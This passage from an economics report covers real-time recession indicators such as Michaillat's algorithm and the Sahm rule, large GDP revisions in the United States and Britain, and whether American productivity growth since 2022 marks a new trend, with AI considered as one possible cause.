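|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The algorithm detected a recession with certainty only a month and a half, on average, before the committee announced it. Allowing for publication delays, the average lead falls to about half a month, because Michaillat dates each warning by the month that the data describe, and BLS publishes those data in the first week of the following month. The final warning for May 2020, for instance, would have come in early June, only days before the committee's announcement.

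The results varied widely between recessions, however. The algorithm was very slow in 1981–1982, when it had only one earlier test to learn from. In 1990, 2001 and 2008 it identified the recession with certainty three or four months before the committee did, after allowing for publication delays. That is probably a fair estimate of how much delay the committee's extra caution added in those recessions, though on the high side, because Michaillat knew how all of them had turned out when he designed the method. Most of the lag came from the time a downturn takes to become unmistakable in any data.

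The evidence on when recessions end is more mixed. Michaillat did not design the algorithm to find the ends, but its recession probability returns to zero once the labor market stops getting worse. After the recessions of 1980, 1990–1991 and 2001, that happened in June 1981, November 1992 and July 2003, each time within about a month of the committee's announcement. In those recoveries, the committee waited while the labor market was still weak. After the two latest recessions, the probability returned to zero in February 2010 and August 2020, seven and 11 months before the committee announced the end. Together with the eight months that Chauvet and Piger's rule would have saved in 2010, this suggests that caution accounted for about half of the 15-month lag after the recession that ended in 2009, and for a larger share of the lag after the 2020 recession.

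### The Sahm rule and the false alarm of 2024

People who need an answer sooner often use a simpler rule based on unemployment alone. The economist Claudia Sahm, in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, defines the indicator as follows:

Sahm indicator = latest three-month average of the unemployment rate − lowest such average in the previous 12 months

A reading of 0.5 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession. Suppose the lowest three-month average of the past year was 3.6 percent, and unemployment in the latest three months was 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent. The latest average is 4.13 percent, so the indicator is at 0.53 points, which is high enough to signal a recession.

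In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) calculate that the Sahm rule identified all nine American recessions between 1960 and 2022 without a false alarm, on average 2.1 months after they began. But Sahm proposed the rule in 2019, with a threshold that fitted the earlier recessions, so only the pandemic recession was a new test. The rule fails for the years before 1960. It also does poorly abroad. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* finds that it identified only four of 11 Japanese recessions.

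In the summer of 2024 the Sahm rule signaled a recession. American unemployment had risen from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.3 percent in July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). The July reading was 0.53, but Michaillat and Saez point out that it would have been 0.49, just below the threshold, if BLS had not rounded the unemployment rate to one decimal place. The unrounded figure reached 0.54 in August. Sahm doubted the signal from the beginning, and Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red, but the ‘Sahm Rule’ creator says*, quotes her as saying that "this time really could be different".

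Michaillat and Saez took the signal more seriously. They had developed a faster rule that also uses job vacancies, which fall when a recession begins. Unemployment and vacancies both give false signals now and then, but rarely at the same time. The rule therefore takes whichever is smaller, the rise in unemployment or the fall in vacancies. This removes many false signals and allows a lower threshold of 0.3 points. A reading above 0.8 points means that a recession is certain, and the probability rises in a straight line in between. In August 2024 the reading was 0.54:

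(0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 48 percent

Michaillat and Saez thought a recession might have begun as early as March 2024. The NBER's dating committee has not declared one for that period. It is very unlikely to do so now, more than two years later, because it has never taken longer than 12 months to announce the start of a recession. Michaillat's later paper treats the episode as a slowdown in the labor market. His algorithm would also have failed, since it would have put the probability of a recession at 100 percent in July 2024.

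The episode shows that a faster rule risks false alarms. Michaillat compared 34 ways of choosing an indicator from past data and tested each on episodes outside those data. The seven methods that chose indicators for their early warnings ranked last. The worst of them picked the single indicator with the earliest warnings. Its monthly recession probabilities for 2023 and 2024 add up to 23 out of a possible 24, so it would have signaled an almost certain recession for nearly two years. Methods that chose indicators for how soon they reached certainty did best overall, although they also gave some false alarm in 2024.

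Michaillat has since added the 2024 slowdown to the algorithm's training data. The indicator it now uses peaked at 0.47 points during that slowdown, so the lower threshold had to rise from 0.35 to 0.47. The upper threshold, above which a recession is considered certain, stayed at 0.53. The two thresholds are now only 0.06 points apart, so a slightly worse slowdown could produce another false alarm. No indicator he built from unemployment alone could identify all 15 recessions since 1929 without error, however he smoothed or scaled the data.

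### No new turning point by late 2026

As of July 2025, the latest entry in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* was dated July 19, 2021. In June 2026, NBER still listed February 2020 as the most recent peak and April 2020 as the most recent trough. Because the committee has taken up to a year to announce the start of a recession, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none has begun in recent months.

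The faster indicators also show no recession. Sahm's real-time series fell from 0.27 in February 2026 to 0.07 in June, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reports a reading of zero and an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent. Michaillat's algorithm put the probability of recession at zero through August.

The series the committee follows agree less well with one another. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) shows output growing at an annualized rate of more than 4 percent in the third quarter, while consumer spending was flat over the latest two months. Output had also been growing faster than employment. The Federal Reserve's annual revision narrowed this gap for industrial production, lowering its growth since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points. But BEA had just raised its estimate of annualized third-quarter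 GDP growth by 0.9 points, so a gap remained.

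## Large GDP revisions in the United States and Britain

Statisticians have sometimes revised GDP, the broadest measure of economic activity, enough to change the account of a recession or a recovery. In January 2009, BEA reported that the American economy had shrunk at an annualized rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. By 2011 it had revised that figure to 8.9 percent. In 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published figures that showed a recession, but a year later its revised figures no longer showed one.

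### The last quarter of 2008

BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Advance)* (2009) estimated that GDP fell by 3.8 percent. Within four weeks, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Preliminary)* (2009) revised the decline to 6.2 percent. The revision of 2.4 percentage points was almost five times the average of 0.5 points that BEA gave for revisions between these two estimates. Forecasters were less surprised because they had expected a decline of 5.4 percent, according to PBS NewsHour's *Economy Shrank 6.2% at End of 2008, Fastest Since 1982* (2009).

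| Date of estimate | Annualized growth in the fourth quarter of 2008 (%) |
|---|---|
| January 30, 2009 | −3.8 |
| February 27, 2009 | −6.2 |
| March 2009 | −6.3 |
| Just before July 29, 2011 | −6.8 |
| July 29, 2011 | −8.9 |

Without annualizing, the estimated fall in output over the quarter grew from 1.0 to 2.3 percent.

The first revision came mostly from December, for which BEA had to assume values for foreign trade, construction and many inventories. The next table compares some of these assumptions with the figures that arrived in February, in billions of dollars at annual rates.

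| | November, as known in January | December, assumed | December, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of goods | 1,166.6 | 1,141.8 | 1,064.7 |
| Imports of goods | 1,795.9 | 1,698.6 | 1,683.5 |
| Change in inventories, nondurable manufacturing | −40.7 | −69.6 | −114.9 |
| Change in inventories, wholesale and retail (excluding motor vehicles) | −82.3 | −119.9 | −122.5 |

The largest error was in exports. They had fallen by an average of $83 billion a month over the previous three months. BEA assumed that they would fall by $25 billion in December, but they fell by $100 billion. Companies were also selling more from stock than BEA had assumed, so less of what their customers bought came from current production. For wholesalers and retailers, the main error was in November, when the new data showed inventories falling at a rate of $116 billion instead of $82 billion.

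In an economy of about $14 trillion, the corrections to trade and to these inventories each equal about 0.2 percent of the quarter's output, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points of annualized growth. This calculation is rough because it ignores price changes. BEA also lowered its estimate of consumer spending.

The revision of July 2011 used data that take much longer to collect, including annual surveys of manufacturers, retailers and service companies. In one update, the Census Bureau lowered its figure for total retail sales in 2009 by 0.9 percent. BEA (2011) explains that recessions make the early data less accurate because some companies close, and others answer surveys only partly or not at all. If statisticians assume that the missing companies did about as well as those that answered, they will underestimate the fall.

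The 2011 revision also changed estimates of the recovery. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2011 (advance estimate)* (2011) reports that output shrank by an average of 0.2 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the first quarter of 2011, whereas the previous figures had shown growth of 0.2 percent a year. Until that July, the official data showed that output had passed its old peak, but the new estimates put it still below that peak. Seskin and Holdren (2012) describe the recession as somewhat less steep after the next annual revision, but the estimated decline for the fourth quarter of 2008 has stayed above 8 percent.

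### What Congress knew in February 2009

The House of Representatives passed its version of the stimulus package, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, on January 28, 2009, two days before BEA published its first estimate for the fourth quarter. That estimate, −3.8 percent, was still the latest official figure when Congress settled on a final package of about $787 billion. President Obama signed the act on February 17, ten days before BEA revised its estimate to −6.2 percent.

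Together with a 0.5 percent decline in the third quarter, that figure implied that output was about 1.1 percent below its peak, which the data at the time put in the second quarter of 2008. In the July 2011 estimates, output at the end of 2008 was 3.3 percent lower than a year earlier.

Some commentators thought even the first figure exaggerated the problem. The Cato Institute's *GDP Down 1%, Not 3.8%* objected that annualized changes are a very poor guide to future trends, and that there was no reason to expect the economy to keep shrinking at that pace. BEA's 2011 estimate shows the economy shrinking faster than that in the following quarter, at a 6.7 percent rate.

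It is hard to say whether better data would have led to a larger package. Members of Congress could see heavy job losses in the monthly employment reports, and the bill's size also depended on what the Senate would pass. But the official figures available to anyone arguing for a larger stimulus showed about a third of the decline in output.

### Missing months and missed turns

Dynan and Elmendorf (2001), in *Do Provisional Estimates of Output Miss Economic Turning Points?*, tested whether errors like this are systematic. They suspected that statisticians who fill in missing data by extending the trend of preceding quarters overstate activity when the economy slows and understate it when growth picks up. Using estimates published since the late 1960s, they found that early figures do tend to miss part of each acceleration or deceleration.

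Suppose, for example, that output has been growing 0.2 percent a month and falls 0.4 percent in the last month of a quarter. A statistician who has no data for that month and assumes another 0.2 percent rise will overstate the month's output by 0.6 percent. This overstates the quarter's output by 0.2 percent, or about 0.8 points of annualized growth. If there had been no turn and output had kept growing 0.2 percent a month, the same assumption would have caused no error.

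For December 2008, however, BEA would have done better to follow the recent trend in exports. It assumed that their collapse would slow, perhaps because falls that large rarely last, and this made the first estimate too optimistic. If it had assumed that exports would fall as much as they had in November, its figure would have been only $11 billion too high instead of $77 billion.

The 2001 recession was so shallow that much smaller corrections changed its appearance. The three successive declines that appeared in the GDP figures during 2002 came with the annual revision of that July. By early 2009 they had disappeared again, as the figures that Cato Institute reproduced show:

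| Quarter | Annualized growth, early 2009 vintage (%) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2000 | −0.5 |
| Fourth quarter of 2000 | 2.1 |
| First quarter of 2001 | −0.5 |
| Second quarter of 2001 | 1.2 |
| Third quarter of 2001 | −1.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2001 | 1.6 |

In this vintage, output in the third quarter of 2001 was 0.2 percent lower than at the end of 2000. Because output was nearly flat, a revision of one or two percentage points could change any of these quarters from growth to decline or the reverse.

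### Did income data show the 2007 downturn sooner?

An analyst who distrusts GDP can check it against GDI, the income-side measure of output. In *The Income- and Expenditure-Side Estimates of U.S. Output Growth* (2010), Federal Reserve economist Nalewaik argued that GDI is the better guide to the business cycle. He found that GDI had swung more than GDP over the previous 25 years, and that the two measures' revisions and their correlations with other cyclical indicators also favored GDI.

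Nalewaik's best example was the recession that began after December 2007. In the data available in spring 2010, GDP had grown 2.5 percent over the four quarters of 2007, while GDI had grown only 0.1 percent, and GDP peaked two quarters later than NBER's date. Based on the GDI figures, he said in 2010 that output had probably slowed sooner and more sharply than GDP indicated. After BEA's July 2011 revision, Nalewaik (2011) reported that the peak in GDP had moved to the fourth quarter of 2007, in line with NBER's date, and that the decline in GDP over the following year had grown from 1.9 to 3.3 percent.

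The revisions support him on how severe the recession was, but less clearly on how early it began. If GDI had been right about 2007, later revisions should have brought GDP growth for that year down toward GDI growth. BEA lowered its estimate of GDP growth only from 2.5 to 2.2 percent, and lowered its estimate of GDI growth from 0.1 to −0.5 percent, which widened the gap. The revisions therefore left unsettled whether output had stalled before the recession.

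BEA considers GDP the more reliable measure because its source data for spending are timelier and more comprehensive than those for income. GDI is also published later, which reduces its lead. GDI has also had large revisions. In 2011, BEA revised its estimate of the 2009 decline in GDI from 2.9 to 4.0 percent, a slightly larger change than its revision of the decline in GDP from 2.6 to 3.5 percent.

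More recent evidence also counts against relying on GDI alone, because GDI nearly stalled in early 2023 but no recession began then. It makes more sense to treat a large gap between GDP and GDI as a warning that the GDP figure is uncertain.

### Britain's vanishing double dip

In Britain, a recession usually means two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, and no committee overrules that definition. British growth rates are not annualized, so a quarterly fall of 0.2 percent would be reported as a fall of about 0.8 percent in American figures, which are.

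By this rule, the country entered its second recession in four years in April 2012, when ONS estimated that GDP had fallen 0.2 percent in the first quarter, after falling in the previous quarter too. Newspapers called it a "double dip". ONS published preliminary estimates like this one less than a month after the quarter ended. Its *Gross domestic product, preliminary estimate* (2016) explains that they were made from output data alone. ONS compared output with income and spending only in later estimates.

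Building's *Fall in construction sector output of 3% in first quarter 2012* (2012) reports that ONS based its estimate of a 3 percent fall on data for only January and February and a judgment about March. According to the article, the fall would probably turn out to be 4 percent if March followed the pattern of earlier years. For construction to have grown over the quarter, output in March would have had to be 40 percent higher than in February.

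| Date of estimate | GDP growth in the first quarter of 2012 (%) |
|---|---|
| April 2012 | −0.2 |
| May 2012 | −0.3 |
| June 2012 | −0.3 |
| Just before June 27, 2013 | −0.1 |
| June 27, 2013 | 0.0 |
| December 2018 | +0.6 |

The early revisions were downward. Building's *Latest data reveals Q1 construction output figures revised down* (2012) reports that ONS changed the fall in first-quarter construction output from 3 to 4.8 percent, enough to take about 0.1 percentage points off GDP growth. Financial Planning Today's *UK GDP fell in the first quarter by more than estimated initially* (2012) gives the resulting estimate, a 0.3 percent fall in GDP. By June, ONS also estimated that GDP had fallen 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2011, according to *Is the consumer squeeze finally coming to an end* (2012), which nevertheless expected the figure for the first quarter of 2012 to be revised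 up.

That revision removed the recession fourteen months after it was announced. HuffPost UK's *Double-Dip Recession Avoided, According To ONS* (2013) explains that ONS reduced its estimate of the fall in construction from 5.7 percent to 4 percent, which raised GDP growth from −0.1 percent to zero. GDP had still fallen 0.1 percent in the previous quarter, according to Ward's *UK GDP revision* (2013), but there were no longer two falls in a row. ONS had also reported a double dip in the early 1990s and removed it in 1998, according to Conway's *Britain's double dip recession close to being revised away*.

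Joe Grice, the chief economist at the ONS, played down the change. BBC's *UK double-dip recession revised away* (2013) quotes him: "relatively small quarterly changes up and down don't affect the overall story." He was right about a single quarter, since an economy that shrinks by 0.1 percent is hardly different from one with zero growth.

*Rewriting history* (2018), from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official budget forecasts, reports that the ONS eventually raised its growth estimate for every quarter from late 2011 to early 2013. The ONS first estimated zero growth for 2012 and later raised this to 1.4 percent, the largest revision to a year's growth since 1992. In December 2012, the weak early figures had led the OBR to conclude that its forecast from a year earlier was too optimistic, and to make its new one more pessimistic. The later revisions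 reversed that conclusion.

The mechanism that Dynan and Elmendorf describe does not fit this case well. ONS reported a turning point in early 2012 that, according to later data, never happened, rather than overlooking a real one. Most of the correction came years after the missing construction figures for March had arrived.

Even the depth of the preceding recession was uncertain. In June 2012, ONS reduced its estimate of the fall in output in 2008–2009 from 7.1 to 6.3 percent. A year later it raised the estimate to 7.2 percent. By 2023 the estimate was back at 6.3 percent, and ONS later changed it to 6.4. Some of these changes came from new data and others from new methods. In 2012, for example, ONS changed the price index it used to remove inflation from GDP, according to OBR's *Rewriting history*.

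### The recovery that ONS found in 2023

On September 1, 2023, ONS (2023) announced that British output at the end of 2021 had been 0.6 percent above its pre-pandemic level of two years earlier, not 1.2 percent below it as previously estimated. BusinessLIVE's *UK economy surpassed its pre-pandemic size earlier than previously thought* (2023) notes that this made the date of the recovery more than a year and a half earlier. The revision also put Britain ahead of Germany, France and Italy at the end of 2021. ONS warned against reading much into the ranking, because other countries had not yet checked their own figures in the same way.

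Most of the change came from two quarters. The ONS revised the fall in GDP in the second quarter of 2020 from 21.0 percent to 20.3 percent, and the growth in the second quarter of 2021 from 6.5 percent to 7.3 percent.

The main reason for the revision was how ONS estimates value added, the part of GDP that each industry contributes:

value added = output − goods and services used up in production

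A bakery's value added, for example, is the value of its bread minus what it spends on flour, electricity and other supplies. Companies report their sales to ONS every month, but ONS gets full data on their purchases only from annual surveys, whose results arrive much later. Until then, it assumes purchases remain a fixed share of output. Its estimates for 2021 used the shares from 2020.

That year was a bad guide. Hospitals had canceled much of their routine work while spending more on supplies to cope with the pandemic, so their purchases were unusually high relative to output. In 2021 the volume of health services grew 30.1 percent and purchases grew 11.9 percent. The growth rates that ONS reports imply that purchases were about 60 percent of output in 2020:

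| | 2020 | 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 130.1 | 30% |
| Purchases | 60 | 67.1 | 12% |
| Value added | 40 | 63.0 | 57% |
| Value added if purchases stay at 60 percent of output | 40 | 52.0 | 30% |

ONS had previously estimated that value added in health services grew 34.6 percent, and raised this to 57.1 percent.

ONS combined the new data in supply and use tables, which show what the economy supplied and who used it, across 112 industries and 112 products. Every product must end up as another company's input, a household purchase, an investment or an export, so ONS can use the tables to find contradictions between its data on output, income and spending. The tables also let ONS adjust outputs and inputs separately for price changes, which matters when input prices rise much faster than output prices. ONS first completes the tables 18 to 24 months after the end of the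 year they cover.

Revisions to individual industries were far larger than the revision to GDP and partly offset each other. ONS raised growth in services in 2021 from 7.0 to 10.9 percent. It cut growth in manufacturing from 9.7 to 1.6 percent, partly because imports had met more of the demand for metal products than it had first estimated. In the early figures, production industries in December 2021 were 2.8 percent above their February 2020 level and services were 1.0 percent below. In the revised figures, production was 10.0 percent below and services were 2.8 percent above. Anyone who used the early data to decide which sector needed help would have chosen services, when production was the weaker one.

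The revision also raised growth in output per hour in 2021 from 1.2 to 1.7 percent. It hardly changed the figures for the years before the pandemic, when the relationship between purchases and output was more stable.

*Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates* (Walton and Dey-Chowdhury, 2026) explains that the fixed-share assumption failed again in 2022, when energy and other inputs became much more expensive and companies used less of them. ONS had to raise its estimate of growth. ONS is now studying whether value added tax records, which cover companies' purchases as well as their sales, could supply purchase data within three months of the end of a quarter. This would let it correct the shares nearly two years sooner in a future shock.

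### What the agencies' reliability studies find

These episodes are unusual. ONS regularly compares its first estimates of quarterly growth with those published three months and three years later. ONS gives the average size of the revisions, regardless of direction, in a study from 2025:

| Period | After three months (points) | After three years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
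| 1990–1999 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2000–2009 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| From 2020 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Outside the pandemic, first estimates have become much more accurate since the 1980s. Part of the improvement dates from 1992, when ONS stopped simply averaging its three measures of GDP and began reconciling them in supply and use tables. Even so, the 0.2 percent fall that started the reports of a double-dip recession was no larger than an ordinary revision in that decade, so ONS could not have known from it whether the economy was shrinking.

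British GDP revisions are largest during recessions and recoveries, when people most need accurate figures. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury separate the last two recessions and their recoveries from the rest of the period since 2000. The average size of revisions over three years was 0.2 points in normal times but 0.5 points in recessions and recoveries, more than the 0.4 percent that the economy grew in an average quarter. Revisions in those periods were upward on average, by 0.2 points. Britain's early figures have therefore tended to be too low around recessions, whereas BEA's were too high in 2008, so a forecaster can't assume that the first estimate of a slump is too mild.

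The ONS adds that the pandemic revisions were not unusual relative to the huge swings in output at the time. That comparison is a fair way to judge statisticians who had to measure a 20 percent fall in one quarter. It is less helpful for telling whether output has regained its old level, because an error that is small relative to the fall can still make output appear above that level when it is below, or below when it is above.

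American first estimates are about as accurate as British ones. Fixler and colleagues found an average revision of 1.21 points to annualized growth, equivalent to about 0.3 points in a quarter. The British average since 2000 is the same, although the American comparison allows more time for revisions.

BEA's finding that its early estimates get the direction of growth right 95 percent of the time is also accurate, but it doesn't measure how far off the estimates are. BEA's July 2011 revision changed growth by an average of 0.9 percentage points over 13 quarters, yet no quarter switched between growth and decline. None of the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021 switched in Britain's 2023 revision either. The early figures had the right direction in all 21 quarters, even though they greatly understated the American recession and did not show the British recovery.

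## The American productivity pickup since 2022

American output per hour has grown about 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from about 1.3 percent in 2013–2019, according to the economist Philip Luck's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (CSIS). Economists disagree about whether the faster growth is a new trend and whether AI contributed to it, and statistical agencies are still revising the figures.

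### The latest figures

Productivity in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.1 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualized growth of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. Manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3 percent, so the gains came from the rest of the economy, mostly services. In the mid-1990s, by contrast, official figures showed stronger productivity growth in manufacturing than in services.

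Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, and BLS has revised several recent quarterly figures considerably. The table gives annualized growth in percent.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

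Productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 was the strongest in two years, and The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked it to heavy business investment in AI. The fourth quarter also looked strong at first, when BLS reported in March 2026 that output had grown 2.6 percent and hours had fallen 0.2 percent. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives revised output growth of 1.5 percent and the same fall in hours, so the whole revision to productivity came from output. The revision also lowered productivity growth over the four quarters of 2025 from 2.8 to 2.5 percent.

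A 43-day federal government shutdown in late 2025 delayed the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) first productivity figure for the third quarter by about two months, to January 8, 2026. BLS also never collected the October 2025 household survey, according to its *The Employment Situation* (2026), so that month has no official unemployment rate, and later revisions cannot supply one.

### Fewer jobs, higher productivity

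The annual benchmark revisions to payroll employment have made recent productivity growth look faster. Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, gives the last three. If output and average hours per job stay the same, a 1 percent cut in the number of jobs means 1 percent fewer hours and about 1 percent more output per hour. Total payroll employment is roughly 158 million, which gives these effects:

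| Year ending | Revision to jobs | Share of all jobs | Effect on productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −598,000 | −0.4% | +0.4 points |
| March 2025 | −898,000 | −0.6% | +0.6 points |
| March 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −0.05% | +0.05 points |

Suppose BLS first estimates that output grew 2.5 percent and hours 1.0 percent in the year to March 2025, which puts productivity growth at a mediocre 1.5 percent. If the benchmark revision then lowers hours growth to 0.4 percent and leaves output growth unchanged, estimated productivity growth rises to a healthy 2.1 percent.

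The first two revisions together lowered the total job count by nearly 1 percent. Spread over 2023–2025, that reduction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than a quarter of the 1.1-point pickup CSIS reports. This estimate is rough because BLS's productivity data exclude government workers and include the self-employed.

The preliminary revision for March 2026 also mixes government and private employment, adding 99,000 government jobs and removing about 178,000 private ones. Only the private jobs affect nonfarm business productivity, so the small total understates the relevant change. That change is still only about 0.13 percent of private employment, and Baker calls the revision's effect on productivity a rounding error.

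Some of the jobs removed in the 2024 and 2025 benchmark revisions may have existed. Large benchmark revisions, such as the downward revision of 902,000 jobs in 2009, usually come at economic turning points, but the economy was growing steadily in 2023 and 2024. The best explanation Baker has seen is immigration. Employers may have counted workers without legal status when they answered the payroll survey, but left them out of their filings with state unemployment insurance agencies. The revisions would then have removed people who were working.

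Some of the evidence fits this. In the revision for March 2025, BLS lowered its employment estimates by 0.9 percent both in hotels and restaurants and in nondurable manufacturing, which includes food processing, compared with 0.6 percent overall. The next revision, which followed a steep drop in immigration, was small. Berger found that the same firms gave different counts to the survey and the insurance system, which also fits. Baker cautions that a serious test would need more detailed industry data.

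If this explanation is right, the original job counts were more accurate and the revised productivity figures are too high. GDP includes the goods and meals these workers produced, because customers paid for them, but the hours data omit the time they worked. Up to 0.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth since 2022 would then be an error that the benchmark revisions introduced.

### Revisions to output in 2026

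GDP revisions have also raised estimates of productivity growth this year. BEA raised its estimate of annualized GDP growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. BLS's estimate of productivity growth for that quarter was still 1.4 percent in early September but had risen to 2.1 percent by November 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

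On November 25, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. BLS had published its estimate of 3.6 percent productivity growth almost three weeks earlier. If all the extra output was in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three quarters of GDP, the sector's output grew about 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 points faster than BLS had assumed. If hours were unchanged, productivity growth for the quarter would be about 4.8 percent. Growth over the latest four quarters would rise by a quarter of the correction, from 2.1 to 2.4 percent.

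In this revision, software accounted for much of the increase in estimated investment, mainly because BEA had received revised price data, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). When measured prices are lower, the same spending counts as more real investment.

Software prices are especially hard to measure when the product is changing quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. If the price index doesn't account for these improvements, official figures understate real investment and output, as they did for some services in the 1990s. The effect on measured TFP is less clear, because software is also an input, and higher real investment eventually raises measured capital too.

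### The jump of 2020

The size of the pickup depends on where the comparison starts. According to the Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, productivity grew 2.0 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, but only 1.3 percent a year when measured from the first quarter of 2021.

These rates imply that productivity rose nearly 6 percent in the five quarters from the end of 2019 to early 2021. At the pre-pandemic pace it would have risen 1.6 percent. Growth of 2.0 percent a year over the full five and three-quarter years adds up to about 12 percent, while growth of 1.3 percent a year over the last four and a half years accounts for only about 6 percent.

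Some of this was probably a change in who was working. Suppose half of all hours are in restaurants, where an hour's work produces $20 of output, and half are in offices, where it produces $80. The average is $50. If closures cut restaurant hours by half, the average rises to $60, although nobody has become more productive. When the restaurants reopen and those hours return, the average falls back to $50.

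Productivity growth slowed once the economy recovered. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Letter Video* (2024) describes this as a recurring pattern in which American productivity rises temporarily in recessions and then returns to its longer-run trend. An analyst who announced a new trend in early 2021 would have been wrong, despite several strong quarters of official data.

Starting the comparison in 2022 also makes the pickup look larger, because of the slump that followed the jump. The end of 2019 is a fairer starting point because it comes before both the jump and the slump. Growth from then on was about 0.7 percentage points faster than in 2013–2019, roughly two thirds of the pickup measured from 2022. This is still a real improvement on the 2010s, but growth was well below the 3 percent a year of 1995–2004.

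John Fernald, who identified the mid-2000s slowdown before most others, had long warned against treating short bursts of productivity growth as a new era. By late 2024, his view was changing. Kitco's *Fed's top expert on productivity sees case for optimism* (2024) reports that his latest article was still mostly skeptical, but that he thought the current surge might not fade as earlier ones had.

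### The San Francisco Fed's probabilities

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published in May 2026 by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster of the San Francisco Fed, estimated how likely it was that such an era had begun. It uses a regime-switching model that, like Kahn and Rich's, allows only two average growth rates, high and low. Each regime tends to last for years, but quarterly growth varies widely around its average.

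Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model infers it from the data. Each new growth figure changes the odds according to how likely that figure would be in each regime:

new odds of high growth = old odds × (probability of the figure in the high regime / probability of the figure in the low regime)

A simplified example shows how slowly this works. Growth averages 3.0 percent in the high regime and 1.3 percent in the low one, and quarterly figures have a standard deviation of 3 points around either average. The regime cannot change during the quarter, and the initial probability of high growth is 57 percent.

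| Growth in the next quarter (%) | New probability of high growth (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 54 |
| 2.1 | 57 |
| 3.6 | 64 |

The first two rows are BLS's successive estimates for the second quarter of 2026. The initial estimate of 1.4 percent was weak evidence against a pickup, but the revised 2.1 percent gives little evidence either way because it is almost exactly halfway between the two averages. Even a strong quarter, like the third quarter of 2026 as first reported, moves the probability by only seven points.

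The starting value of 57 percent is the San Francisco Fed's result for the fourth quarter of 2025, based on labor productivity. The probability based on total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, was only 21 percent. Abdelrahman and Foerster conclude that neither measure gives strong evidence of a new regime, and they regard TFP as the more fundamental driver of long-run growth.

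A 57 percent probability of the high regime is only slightly better than even, but it can still change a forecast. In the simplified example, expected growth is 0.57 × 3.0 + 0.43 × 1.3 = 2.3 percent, a full point above the low regime's average. Using an earlier version of the model, Matthes and Seitelman (2020) found in *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* that the economy had been in the low regime since 2004. They forecast productivity growth of 0.6 percent in 2025 if the economy stayed there, but allowing for a switch raised the average forecast to about 1.1 percent.

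Abdelrahman and Foerster also asked what their model would have shown in the middle of the 1990s revival. With data through 2025, the model clearly identifies a high-growth regime in the late 1990s, partly because it uses data from the years that followed. They therefore ran it again with data ending in 1997. The estimated probability of a high-growth regime rose in 1996 and 1997 and was higher with labor productivity than with TFP, but it did not come close to certainty with either measure. The gap between the two measures was similar to the one in 2025.

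Even this test was easier than the one economists faced in the 1990s, because it used today's revised figures. The first official figure for 1996 showed productivity growth of less than 1 percent.

Abdelrahman and Foerster take the similarity as a reason for cautious optimism. It does show that the model would give an inconclusive result near the start of a real boom. But the model would also give inconclusive results during some temporary upswings, and one past success is not enough to establish how often such a result comes before a lasting boom.

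A year earlier, the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) used a related model and put the probability of a high-growth regime lower, at 41 percent. That model had detected the shifts it dates to 1997 and 2005 within about two years. If a new regime began around the end of 2022, the evidence for it has accumulated more slowly, perhaps because the change is smaller.

### Is AI beginning to show?

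Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies information technology, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains from AI had become visible in the official data. BLS had just lowered its count of jobs, and he estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025. The first official figure for growth over the four quarters of 2025 was 2.8 percent, later revised to 2.5 percent. Average productivity in 2025 was only 2.1 percent higher than in 2024.

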